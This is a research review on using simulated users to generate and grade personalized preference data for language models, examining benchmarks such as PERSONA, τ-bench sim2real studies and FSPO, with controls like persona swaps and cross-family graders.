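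More generally, if the generator matches people on a share q of pairs and the model matches the generator on a share s, the model's agreement with people is (1 - q) + (2q - 1)s. With q at 70%, each extra point in the simulated score adds 0.4 points of agreement with people, so raising the score from 90% to 95% raises agreement from 66% to 68%. With q at 50%, a higher score doesn't change agreement. For atypical users, q may be even lower. If the generator gets only 40% of their choices right, the same increase in score lowers the model's agreement with them from 42% to 41%.

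### PERSONA's 96%

PERSONA is a well-documented case of simulated users both training and grading a model. Castricato and colleagues labelled GPT-4's rewrite as preferred in every pair, and GPT-4's choices when playing the persona matched 96% of these labels.

This result rules out the possibility that GPT-4 often ignored the profile or made the answer worse in ways it could recognize, since either would have lowered the figure. But GPT-4 could pick the rewrite 96% of the time whether real people with these profiles would prefer it in 90% of cases or in 50%. The 96% therefore measures consistency between two uses of GPT-4, not the accuracy of the labels.

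Castricato and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to separate a model's general ability from how well it suits a user. PRISM's responses came from models of very different ability, so they used GPT-4 for every response. They also wanted a test that anyone could repeat, which would test new models against "the same preference distribution, which generated the data". Any research group can send new responses to GPT-4 for as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

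A fixed test like this is good for comparing methods. If one method needs 20 labels per persona to reach a given score and another needs 80, the first learns GPT-4's version of these users from fewer labels. Researchers can also use the test to check whether a chatbot that asks questions recovers a persona hidden from it, or whether a change to their code broke something. Showing that the better method also suits real people better requires separate evidence, because a method can score higher by learning GPT-4's habits.

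In the benchmark built on PERSONA, a judge with the profile grades each new response by deciding whether it still needs revision to be subtly personalized. Models that hadn't seen the profile passed only about 5% of the time, almost regardless of size, so a generally good answer isn't enough to pass. Testing models without the profile is a useful control, but a judge looking for tailoring will also fail a plain answer that a real person would have liked best.

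When each model had up to 16 attempts, Llama 3 70B did better than every OpenAI model tested, and GPT-4o was among the worst. These results don't suggest that the judge, which OpenAI also developed, simply favoured OpenAI's models.

### How far simulated results were from real ones in 2026

Several studies from 2026 ran the same evaluation, or nearly the same one, with both simulated and real users. The largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers who are normally played by a language model. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

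The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people, probably because they volunteered information early and rarely pushed back. The researchers combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

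The ratings are closer to preference data. After each conversation, the human customer and GPT-5.1 both rated the agent. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, but 0.15 points lower for task success. Subtracting the same constant from every GPT-5.1 rating wouldn't correct all three differences.

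The study also did not find that a grader without a language model was safer. τ-bench automatically compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and judged 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

Those customers were still acting out an assigned goal, so they had no reason to lose interest. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off a sample of these transcripts at several points and had a simulator write the customer's next message from the customer's profile and the real conversation so far. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

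The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.40 points for customers who didn't pay, compared with only 0.09 points for those who eventually did. The customers who didn't pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked the price.

The difference between buyers and non-buyers stayed about as large when Chen replaced either the model that played the customer or the model that rated the messages with one from another family. Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This almost eliminated the average error but barely changed the difference between the two groups, because the simulator now resisted too much when playing buyers. Checking only the average would therefore have missed the problem. The scale depends on a language model's ratings of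 short messages in one unusual market, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

Results are more favourable in search. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had simulated users judge the passages that 12 search systems returned, then compared the resulting ranking of systems with one based on human assessments from NIST, the US standards agency. Kendall's tau was 0.66 on one year's collection and 0.91 on each of the next two. The ranking was just as good without personas, with a tau of 0.79 compared with 0.72 with them in a repeated scoring of the first collection. Most errors involved systems of similar quality. Among the six closest systems, tau was 0.33 in the first year and 0.87 in the second.

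The same simulator was much worse at estimating how well search worked for users. On 116 turns from the second collection, the human-written queries found very little, averaging 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the simulator's queries scored 0.136 higher. When the human query found nothing relevant, the simulated query found something 57% of the time. A developer relying on the simulator might have released a system that fails most of its users. Training the simulator on real queries cut the 57% to 14%, while a prompt asking for short queries removed only part of the overestimate.

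### What this means for preference data

AutoSim's rankings held up because people largely agree on whether a passage answers a question. A capable judge can assess this without knowing who is asking, which is why the persona made no difference. Personalized preference data, by contrast, are meant to capture cases where Ruth and Deniz disagree and neither is mistaken. AutoSim's success at ranking search systems is therefore a reason to trust simulated users on general quality, such as which of two clearly different chatbots most people will like. Close comparisons are risky even on general quality, as when one PRISM-X simulation ranked the prompted model above the base model.

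The inflated results probably carry over better, because a generator that is too patient with a customer service agent is likely to be too patient with a chatbot. Chen's result also has a close parallel in preference data, where errors that cancel out on average can be concentrated among the people who want something different. But none of these studies compared how simulated and real individuals choose between the same two responses, so we can't convert the gaps they measured into an error rate for preference labels.

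### Does the score depend on the persona?

Researchers can run three inexpensive controls without new human data: swapping the personas between users, removing the personas, and training a model on the same labels with no information about the user.

Swapping in another person's profile shows whether a model uses the facts about this particular person or would do as well with anyone's. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversations, the match between profile and user explained 66% of the effect of adding a profile when users were expressive, but only 34% when they gave little feedback. Without a swap, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the match. Swapping can also confirm that the right profile helps. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which uses the past behaviour of trading wallets to predict their owners' decisions, the right profile substantially reduced errors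 about what the owner believed, compared with a random profile or none. The benefit was less reliable for the size of trades.

If the score drops when a user's profile is swapped for a random stranger's, the model might only be missing some relevant background, because the two profiles differ in topic as well as taste. *Less Is Personal* (2026) addresses this by testing several swaps. The strictest replaces one of the user's records with another person's record on similar content, while looser ones use a random person's record or another person's whole profile. If the score drops even under the strictest swap, the model is more likely to be using something about the person.

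It is best to test a model both with the wrong persona and with no persona, because the two controls measure different things. Suppose a model scores 75% with the right persona, 72% with none and 60% with the wrong one. The right persona adds only three points, and the other 12 points of the gap between right and wrong personas come from misleading information. The no-persona score also shows how much of a benchmark depends on general quality. On *Personalized RewardBench*, that score was so high that a personalized model could reach 75% without having learned anything about its users.

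Comparing the personalized model with one trained on as much data but without user information reveals both collapse and the tailored-text shortcut. If either has occurred, the model without user information will match the personalized one.

A loop can pass all three controls and still be wrong about people. Suppose a generator labels the short answer as preferred for nearly every older adult. Swapping personas will lower the score sharply, removing them will lower it too, and the model without user information will do worse than the personalized one. The controls establish only that the labels depend on the personas, and stereotyped labels depend on them strongly. Eldagla and colleagues also used a swap when they compared users' own rewards with other people's, and the large benefit for planted preferences disappeared with real people.

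The persona can also change choices that it shouldn't affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only a simulated user's attitude to risk or to waiting, then checked unrelated choices, such as between a bright and a muted phone case. When the profile said the user had no preference about the unrelated matter, the chance of picking a given option moved by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7–76.3% of test cases across five open models. When the profile stated a preference instead, shifts that large occurred in at most 3.6% of cases.

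In a swap, all of that movement would count as evidence that the persona works. Ren and colleagues' method suggests a further control, changing one detail that has no bearing on the choice and checking whether the label stays the same. Asking the model isn't a substitute, since the models correctly reported having no colour preference, but the attitude to risk still affected their choice.

### A grader from another model family

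Using a different developer's model as the grader addresses preference leakage. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) does this sensibly. Qwen-3-32B labels the training pairs, gpt-oss-20b grades the trained models, and two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task to check the grader. The researchers also warn that a judge can give the same answer every time without reflecting human preferences. But 50 comparisons is a small check. If the grader agreed with people on 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

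The main weakness is that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with trusted labels. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent.

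Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ), so these three provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Six leading models provided as much as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small, weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

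Suppose, in the earlier example, that a second grader also matches people on 70% of pairs and its errors correlate at 0.56 with the generator's. The two will agree on about 82% of pairs, and the trained model will score about 78% with the new grader. That is well below the original 95% but still ten points above the true 68%. If the errors were independent, the score would be 57%, which is too low. With a new grader, we can detect that the first score was inflated, but the new score isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model agrees with people.

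These correlations come from tasks with one agreed answer and no personas. The problem could be smaller or larger when judges predict individual tastes, but models trained on similar text plausibly also share stereotypes. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared chatbots with models built for making decisions and found that both erred on many of the same cases.

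### Real people held out

Only labels from real people can show whether the persona moves the score in the right direction. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers asked users of a personalized research assistant which of its outputs they liked, then had four language models predict the answers using the same papers and other context the users had, plus six examples. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer, so simulated feedback from them would have missed what the users disliked.

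People can also test the trained system directly. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared two customer service agents, one trained partly on conversations with more human-like simulated users and the other only on conversations with ordinary, cooperative ones. Then 36 people used the agents in 239 live chats without knowing which was which. The first agent succeeded in 36.4% of chats and the second in 29.5%. With about 120 chats for each agent, a difference this size could easily be chance, but the live results could have contradicted the simulated ones. FSPO's developers similarly measured win rates with both simulated users and people.

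A human check covers only the people who took part and the responses they saw. If researchers adjust the generator until it matches the held-out people, those people no longer provide an independent test, so researchers need one group for improving the generator and another for the final test.

The number of labels needed depends on the question. About 330 independent choices are enough to estimate a figure of 68% to within five points either way, and so to rule out 95%. Detecting a two-point difference between two methods can take thousands, and more if many of the choices come from the same few people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same.

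## Does training on simulated users help real people, and do more varied personas help?

Training on simulated users probably helps real people, at least compared with leaving a small model untuned. It is much less clear how much of the benefit comes from adapting to individuals. Nobody seems to have changed only the variety of the personas and then tested the trained models on real users.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt so far in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization). They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on simulated users' choices, then had 50 real people compare its responses with those of models that didn't personalize.

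### Learning to read a few choices

FSPO uses meta-learning, treating each user as a separate small learning problem. A training example contains up to eight choices by one simulated user, a new request, and two responses labelled with that user's preference. The model learns to make the preferred response more probable, given the earlier choices. After training on many users, it should infer a new person's preferences from a few choices in its prompt, with no further training.

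The training rule is close to the DPO method used in PRISM-X. Let x be the prompt, including the user's earlier choices, and let a be the preferred response and b the other one. The gap that training has opened between them is

h = log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) - log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))

where π and π₀ are again the model during and before training. DPO always rewards a wider gap. Singh and colleagues mostly used a variant called IPO, which minimizes (h - 1/(2β))² and so aims for a gap of fixed size, set by β.

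The model's only information about a user is a set of two-way choices, and eight of these can form at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Singh and colleagues accept this limit because they expect it to help the model transfer from simulated to real users. Short lists of choices look alike whether they come from real or simulated users, whereas a profile written by GPT-4o might look nothing like one a real person would write.

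In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user based on their choices, then uses it when answering. During training, it learns to prefer descriptions that are closer in meaning to the persona that produced the choices. This training needs simulated users because there is no correct description of a real person to compare against.

One published example shows how loosely a model's output can match the persona. The persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who is interested in van life and values long-term financial security. The persona includes nothing about nature, but the model described someone "nature-loving" who cares about the environment, and suggested volunteering at community gardens, nature reserves and animal shelters.

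### What the simulated users were like

The data cover three tasks:

- **Reviews:** write about a film or book in the user's style, which is positive or negative and short or long.
- **Explanations:** explain something at the user's level of education.
- **Roleplay:** answer everyday questions for 1,500 personas, such as "Can you recommend a good podcast?"

Together they contain 1.38 million examples, including the test sets. Only about 420,000 belong to Roleplay, the task whose model was used in the human study. The researchers deliberately left out questions about values and politics, which make up much of PRISM.

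The approach borrows an idea from robotics called domain randomization. A robot trained in one simulated room may fail in a real room where the light or friction is slightly different, so engineers vary these properties across many simulated rooms, hoping that the real room will fall within the range. Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to users. If the simulated users are varied enough, a real person should resemble a blend of the users the model was trained on.

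The analogy is weaker in one important respect, because a robotics engineer can list the properties that matter and set a generous range for each, whereas language models supply the range for simulated users. A taste that the models rarely express may therefore be missing from all 1,500 personas. If none of the personas likes crude jokes, Colin is outside the range, however much they vary in other ways.

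### Varied responses, consistent users

Singh and colleagues wanted the data to be diverse and consistent. For diversity, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question and then write a response from each. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. They also used several models to write responses. To check the effect, they measured how similar in meaning ten responses to the same question were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar.

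| How the responses were written | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, low temperature | 0.96 |
| One model, higher temperature | 0.94 |
| One model, a different persona for each response | 0.81 |
| One model, a different viewpoint for each response | 0.78 |
| Several models, a different viewpoint for each response | 0.71 |

Raising the temperature barely helped, as the studies of collapse also found. Asking for viewpoints helped a lot, and it also gives simulated users substantive points to disagree on.

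Consistency was harder because the first profiles had little detail. They started from age, gender and location, which don't determine whether someone prefers vegan cake or steak, so a simulated user might favour vegan food in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To prevent this, the researchers gave a model such as GPT-4o each profile and a set of response pairs. If the profile determined the choice, the model labelled the pair. If it didn't, the model picked a response at random and added a line to the profile that would lead to the same choice next time. The researchers then relabelled all the pairs using the finished profile.

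To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o label each pair ten times and calculated the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if the label never changes and 0.69 nats for a coin flip. Refinement lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13. An entropy of 0.13 corresponds to GPT-4o picking the same response about 97% of the time. The original profiles may have given GPT-4o almost no information about which response to pick. Ten coin flips rarely split exactly five and five, so random labels would also average about 0.64 if the researchers calculated the entropy separately for each pair.

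The drop shows that the labels became repeatable, but not that they became more lifelike, and they may have become less so. Ruth has a clear taste but picks the A-type response only 88% of the time, an entropy of 0.37. Many real people don't care whether a recipe is vegan, or would choose differently next week. Refinement replaces that indifference with a firm preference and a reason for it. Two other steps have a similar effect. The researchers discarded pairs where the label changed with the order of the responses, which are often close calls, and regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much.

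A model trained on such decisive users may infer too much from a real person's choices. If someone picks the vegan cake on a whim, the model may take it as evidence of a real preference, because its simulated users rarely chose on a whim.

Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks protect against stereotypes, because any starting profile can develop any pattern of preferences. This is an advantage over asking a model what a typical 53-year-old woman likes. But a model still writes the reasons and the responses, so its usual patterns can reappear there. The paper illustrates the personas' diversity with three examples, an artist from Asia, a Swiss financial analyst and an activist from Africa, but all three are interested in nature or sustainability.

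### Results with simulated users

GPT-4o read each user's profile and compared every model's responses with those of the untuned Llama model. The untuned model would win 50% of the time against itself.

| Model | What it has about the user | Win rate in Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate preferred responses | earlier choices | 62.8% |
| Untuned | earlier choices | 63.2% |
| VPL | earlier choices | 67.3% |
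| Tuned with IPO | nothing | 72.4% |
| FSPO | earlier choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a predicted description | earlier choices | 90.3% |
| Untuned | the true persona | 90.9% |

(One sentence in the paper calls the 1,500 people in this test "real users", but they are simulated.)

The model with no information about the user beat three models that had some. Its lead over 50% was about two-thirds of FSPO's, so most of FSPO's advantage in this test could come from learning what these users generally like. The remaining ten points are good evidence that FSPO adapts to simulated individuals. But GPT-4o also helped write the profiles, so the test is circular, like any loop in which related simulated users both train and grade a model.

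### The human study

For the human study, Singh and colleagues used the online platform Prolific to recruit 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents. Participants first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. FSPO used these choices to personalize its answers to 11 more questions, and participants compared each answer with one from another model, in random order.

FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the untuned model and 72.3% of comparisons with a supervised model trained to imitate the varied responses in the dataset. To make the comparisons fair, the researchers had the untuned model write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and matched the number of viewpoints in each pair of responses. FSPO therefore didn't win just by writing longer responses, which often have an advantage.

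These results are the best evidence in this section that training on simulated choices can help a model produce responses real people want. They don't show how much of the gain comes from personalization, because participants never saw responses from the unpersonalized IPO model, which had learned what the same simulated users preferred on average. Comparing against the supervised model doesn't fill this gap, because a model doesn't learn which viewpoints people like better by imitating many of them.

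When real people replaced GPT-4o, FSPO's win rate against the untuned model fell from 82.6% to 68.2%. If the other IPO-trained model, which wasn't personalized, had lost the same proportion of its lead over 50%, it would have won about 62.5% of its comparisons, and the gain from personalization would be almost six points. But general improvements may well carry over to real people better than personal ones do. If the unpersonalized model had kept the 72.4% it scored with GPT-4o, it would have done better than FSPO. In PRISM-X, which did include a pooled model, tuning to the individual added only a little.

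A second useful control would have been to personalize some answers using another participant's choices. If people liked those answers just as much, FSPO would have been learning what people like in general.

The significance test also overstates the evidence. Singh and colleagues report a p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ for the hypothesis that FSPO is no better than the baseline. That is roughly what a 68% win rate would give with 250 independent answers, so the test seems to have pooled repeated answers from the same people. Someone who likes FSPO's style will tend to keep picking it, so each further answer from that person adds less information than an answer from someone new. In the extreme case where each person always made the same choice, there would be only 50 independent observations, and 34 wins out of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.008. The advantage over the untuned model is therefore probably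 real, but much less certain than the published p-value suggests.

The study was also narrow. The researchers call it preliminary, and they chose the questions themselves, partly to suit participants' demographics. Someone choosing from nine responses may be easier to please when asking for a podcast recommendation than when asking about a family quarrel.

### A surprisingly high score on PRISM

Singh and colleagues report in an appendix that FSPO predicted held-out choices in PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalized IPO. This comparison does include the right control, and the labels are first-person. But they describe the test as running FSPO on PRISM, which suggests that they trained it on PRISM's own choices. If so, the result supports the learning method but doesn't show transfer from simulated users.

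FSPO's 21-point lead over the unpersonalized model is also large enough to warrant caution. P-GenRM led by only two or three points on the PRISM pairs that Ryan and colleagues selected. Their selection could explain part of the difference, since they kept only pairs that divided AI judges.

Overlap between the example pairs and the test pairs could also explain the result. PRISM participants often rated several responses to the same message, so if the examples show that someone preferred A to B and B to C, a model can infer that they preferred A to C without having learned anything about their taste. The appendix doesn't describe how the researchers separated the pairs, so we can't tell whether this happened.

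### More labels are not more varied personas

"Diverse data" can mean personas who want different things, responses that offer different things, or questions that cover more topics. These usually increase together, along with the size of the dataset, so if a model trained on more diverse data improves, any of them could be the reason.

Singh and colleagues write that diversity and consistency are crucial for transfer to real users, but their two ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) test the effect of quantity.

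| Share of each user's labels used in training | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70.1% | 69.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |

| Earlier choices shown to the model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 82.6% |

More labels per user helped, apart from a small dip at 25%, and so did more choices in the prompt. The number and variety of personas stayed the same, and the test users were simulated. The measurements of similarity and entropy describe the data but don't show what a model learns from it. To support the claim about transfer, the researchers would have had to train models on less varied responses or unrefined personas and test those models with real people too.

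### From 10 personas to 1,000

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* does vary the number of personas. It studies a proactive assistant, which has to decide when to interrupt someone as well as what to say. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each persona and reacted, as that persona, to the assistant's suggestions. For example, someone who is cooking might welcome a reminder while washing their hands but not while chopping. The reactions gave about 100,000 training examples, each labeled with the kinds of preference involved, such as timing or how much control the user keeps. The researchers used these examples to tune the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model that FSPO used.

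In simulation, the assistant made the right decision about whether to interrupt 14% of the time before training and 82% after. A model tuned only to imitate good responses, without the marked preferences, reached 39%.

The researchers then compared training on 10, 100 and 1,000 personas, with 100 activities for each. The assistant clearly improved from 10 to 100 personas, especially in its timing. From 100 to 1,000, timing and overall quality got slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data.

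The amount of data also grew tenfold at each step, so the first improvement could have come from more personas or just from more examples. The plateau is more informative, since increasing both personas and data tenfold didn't help. It also shows that demographic variety doesn't guarantee varied preferences. The 1,000 personas matched their census-based source to within three percentage points on age, education, occupation and several other traits.

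All of this depends on GPT-4.1 playing the test users. When other models played them, the same assistant's scores changed a great deal.

| Model playing the users | Correct decisions about interrupting | Users' rating of the interaction (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 0.62 |

The assistant may have mostly learned GPT-4.1's predictions of when people like to be interrupted. Its performance could likewise have plateaued at 100 personas because it had learned the patterns in GPT-4.1's output by then. Real people might have benefited from more varied personas, or stopped benefiting sooner.

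Two further studies involved real people, and neither varied the number of personas. In the first, 34 participants each compared ten pairs of responses to everyday situations and preferred the personalized response 62% of the time. But the researchers had personalized these responses for simulated users, not for the participants, so the result shows that people often found the responses more suitable in general. The researchers handle the statistics more carefully than Singh and colleagues do. They count each participant as one observation, calculate that 34 people are enough to detect a preference rate of about 74%, and treat the 62% as descriptive.

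In the second study, some participants did have an assistant that adapted to them. The study split participants into three groups of about 11, and those whose assistant learned from their feedback over ten interactions reported more trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same. With groups this small, the result is suggestive at best. It is evidence for learning from real feedback, but it doesn't show whether training on simulated users helped, because every assistant that adapted had first been trained on them.

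The evidence from PersonaGym has the same gap. Ma and colleagues used its roughly 2,000 personas to train a model that rewrites a user's request to reflect the user's tastes before a chatbot answers it. On a test set of real interactions, the rewriting raised the personalization score from 5.5 to between 7.1 and 7.4 out of 10, and the chatbot did the task almost as well. But a language model gave the scores, and the researchers didn't test whether fewer or less varied personas would have worked as well.

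### Profiles drawn from real behaviour

Li and colleagues came closest to testing persona variety on real people. They compared 826 profiles built from Bluesky posts with a set of invented ones, using the same training method for both. For each kind of profile, GPT-OSS-120B predicted what the person described would like, and five smaller models learned from its predictions. The researchers then tested how well the tuned models predicted real people's reactions to films, books, news and music from what those people had liked before.

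The Bluesky profiles were far more varied than the invented ones. The entropy of birth countries was 3.6 for the Bluesky profiles, 0.9 for the invented profiles and 4.3 for PRISM's participants. If these figures are in bits, they correspond to about 12, 2 and 20 equally common countries.

The table shows average F1 scores for four of the five models. It leaves out Olmo3 7B because that model answered "no" to nearly everything before training, which makes its gains look enormous.

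| What the models predicted | No training | Invented profiles | Bluesky profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Books | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| News | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Music | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| AI responses (PRISM) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Simulated preferences clearly helped with books. The Bluesky profiles did better than the invented ones with both books and films, so the kind of profile can matter. They had no advantage with PRISM, the only one of these tests about AI responses. Li and colleagues say this is because they had to convert their free-form profiles into PRISM's fixed categories, which lost much of the detail.

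These results don't show the effect of variety alone, because the Bluesky profiles are also more realistic and describe people's actual interests. An extra experiment with films suggests that variety may matter more than realism. Two models trained on the census-based Nemotron personas got more than 90% of the improvement that Bluesky profiles gave over simple invented ones. For Gemma3 4B, the scores were 0.408 with simple invented profiles, 0.452 with Nemotron and 0.456 with Bluesky. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one dataset and two models, and the Nemotron personas are also more detailed than the simple ones.

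Training on simulated users can do harm, as it did for music. Most real listeners return to artists they know, but the simulated listeners did so less often or not at all. In the real data, 56% of the tracks people liked were by an artist already in their history, compared with 24% in the training data with Bluesky profiles and none with invented ones. Nearly a third of the Bluesky profiles didn't mention music. The training data also had equal numbers of likes and dislikes, while 90% of the real test items were dislikes, so the tuned models predicted "yes" too often.

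Li and colleagues also tested answers to real users' open-ended questions. Models trained on Bluesky profiles got the best average scores, but the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had also produced the training data. Some tuned models also used the profile when it wasn't relevant. For example, one framed its answer to a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*.

Basing profiles on behaviour helps only if they stay close to that behaviour. In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026), researchers trained a model to write personas from records of users' behaviour. When they stopped rewarding it for matching each persona to the supporting records, the personas became worse at predicting what users did next. Li and colleagues' profiles passed a related check, in which Claude Opus 4.8 found a supporting post for 88% of the claims in a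 sample of 50.

### Which kind of variety should matter?

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the number of users may matter less than how they differ. It represents each user's taste as a set of weights on features that all users share. The condition for a system to learn to personalize quickly is that users differ along every direction of taste that could change which response is best for someone. "Quickly" means that halving the remaining error takes a fixed number of extra labels instead of doubling the total number of labels.

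Suppose the simulated users are a thousand variations on Ruth and Deniz, who differ in how much discussion they want. A model can learn that difference very well from them, but it learns nothing about how much people differ in their taste for crude jokes. Adding a few users like Colin would help with that, while another thousand variations on Ruth and Deniz would not. Differences that never change the best response, such as the number of sons in a profile, add no useful variety.

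The theorem concerns learning from users' own preferences, so it doesn't cover the errors a generator makes when it simulates those preferences. But it fits the results with simulated users quite well. Going from 100 personas to 1,000 may have added few new directions of taste, and the music data lacked an important one, loyalty to an artist. The theorem also suggests that the number of personas and how different their descriptions look are poor measures of whether a dataset is varied enough. It would be better to check whether the simulated users disagree about the same things as real people.

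A direct experiment would train three models using the same questions, responses and total number of labels. The first would learn from 1,500 personas with varied tastes, the second from 1,500 with similar tastes, and the third from the varied personas' labels with no record of who gave them. Real people would then supply a few choices of their own and compare the three models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If the first model beat the third but not the second, personalization would be helping but the extra variety would not.
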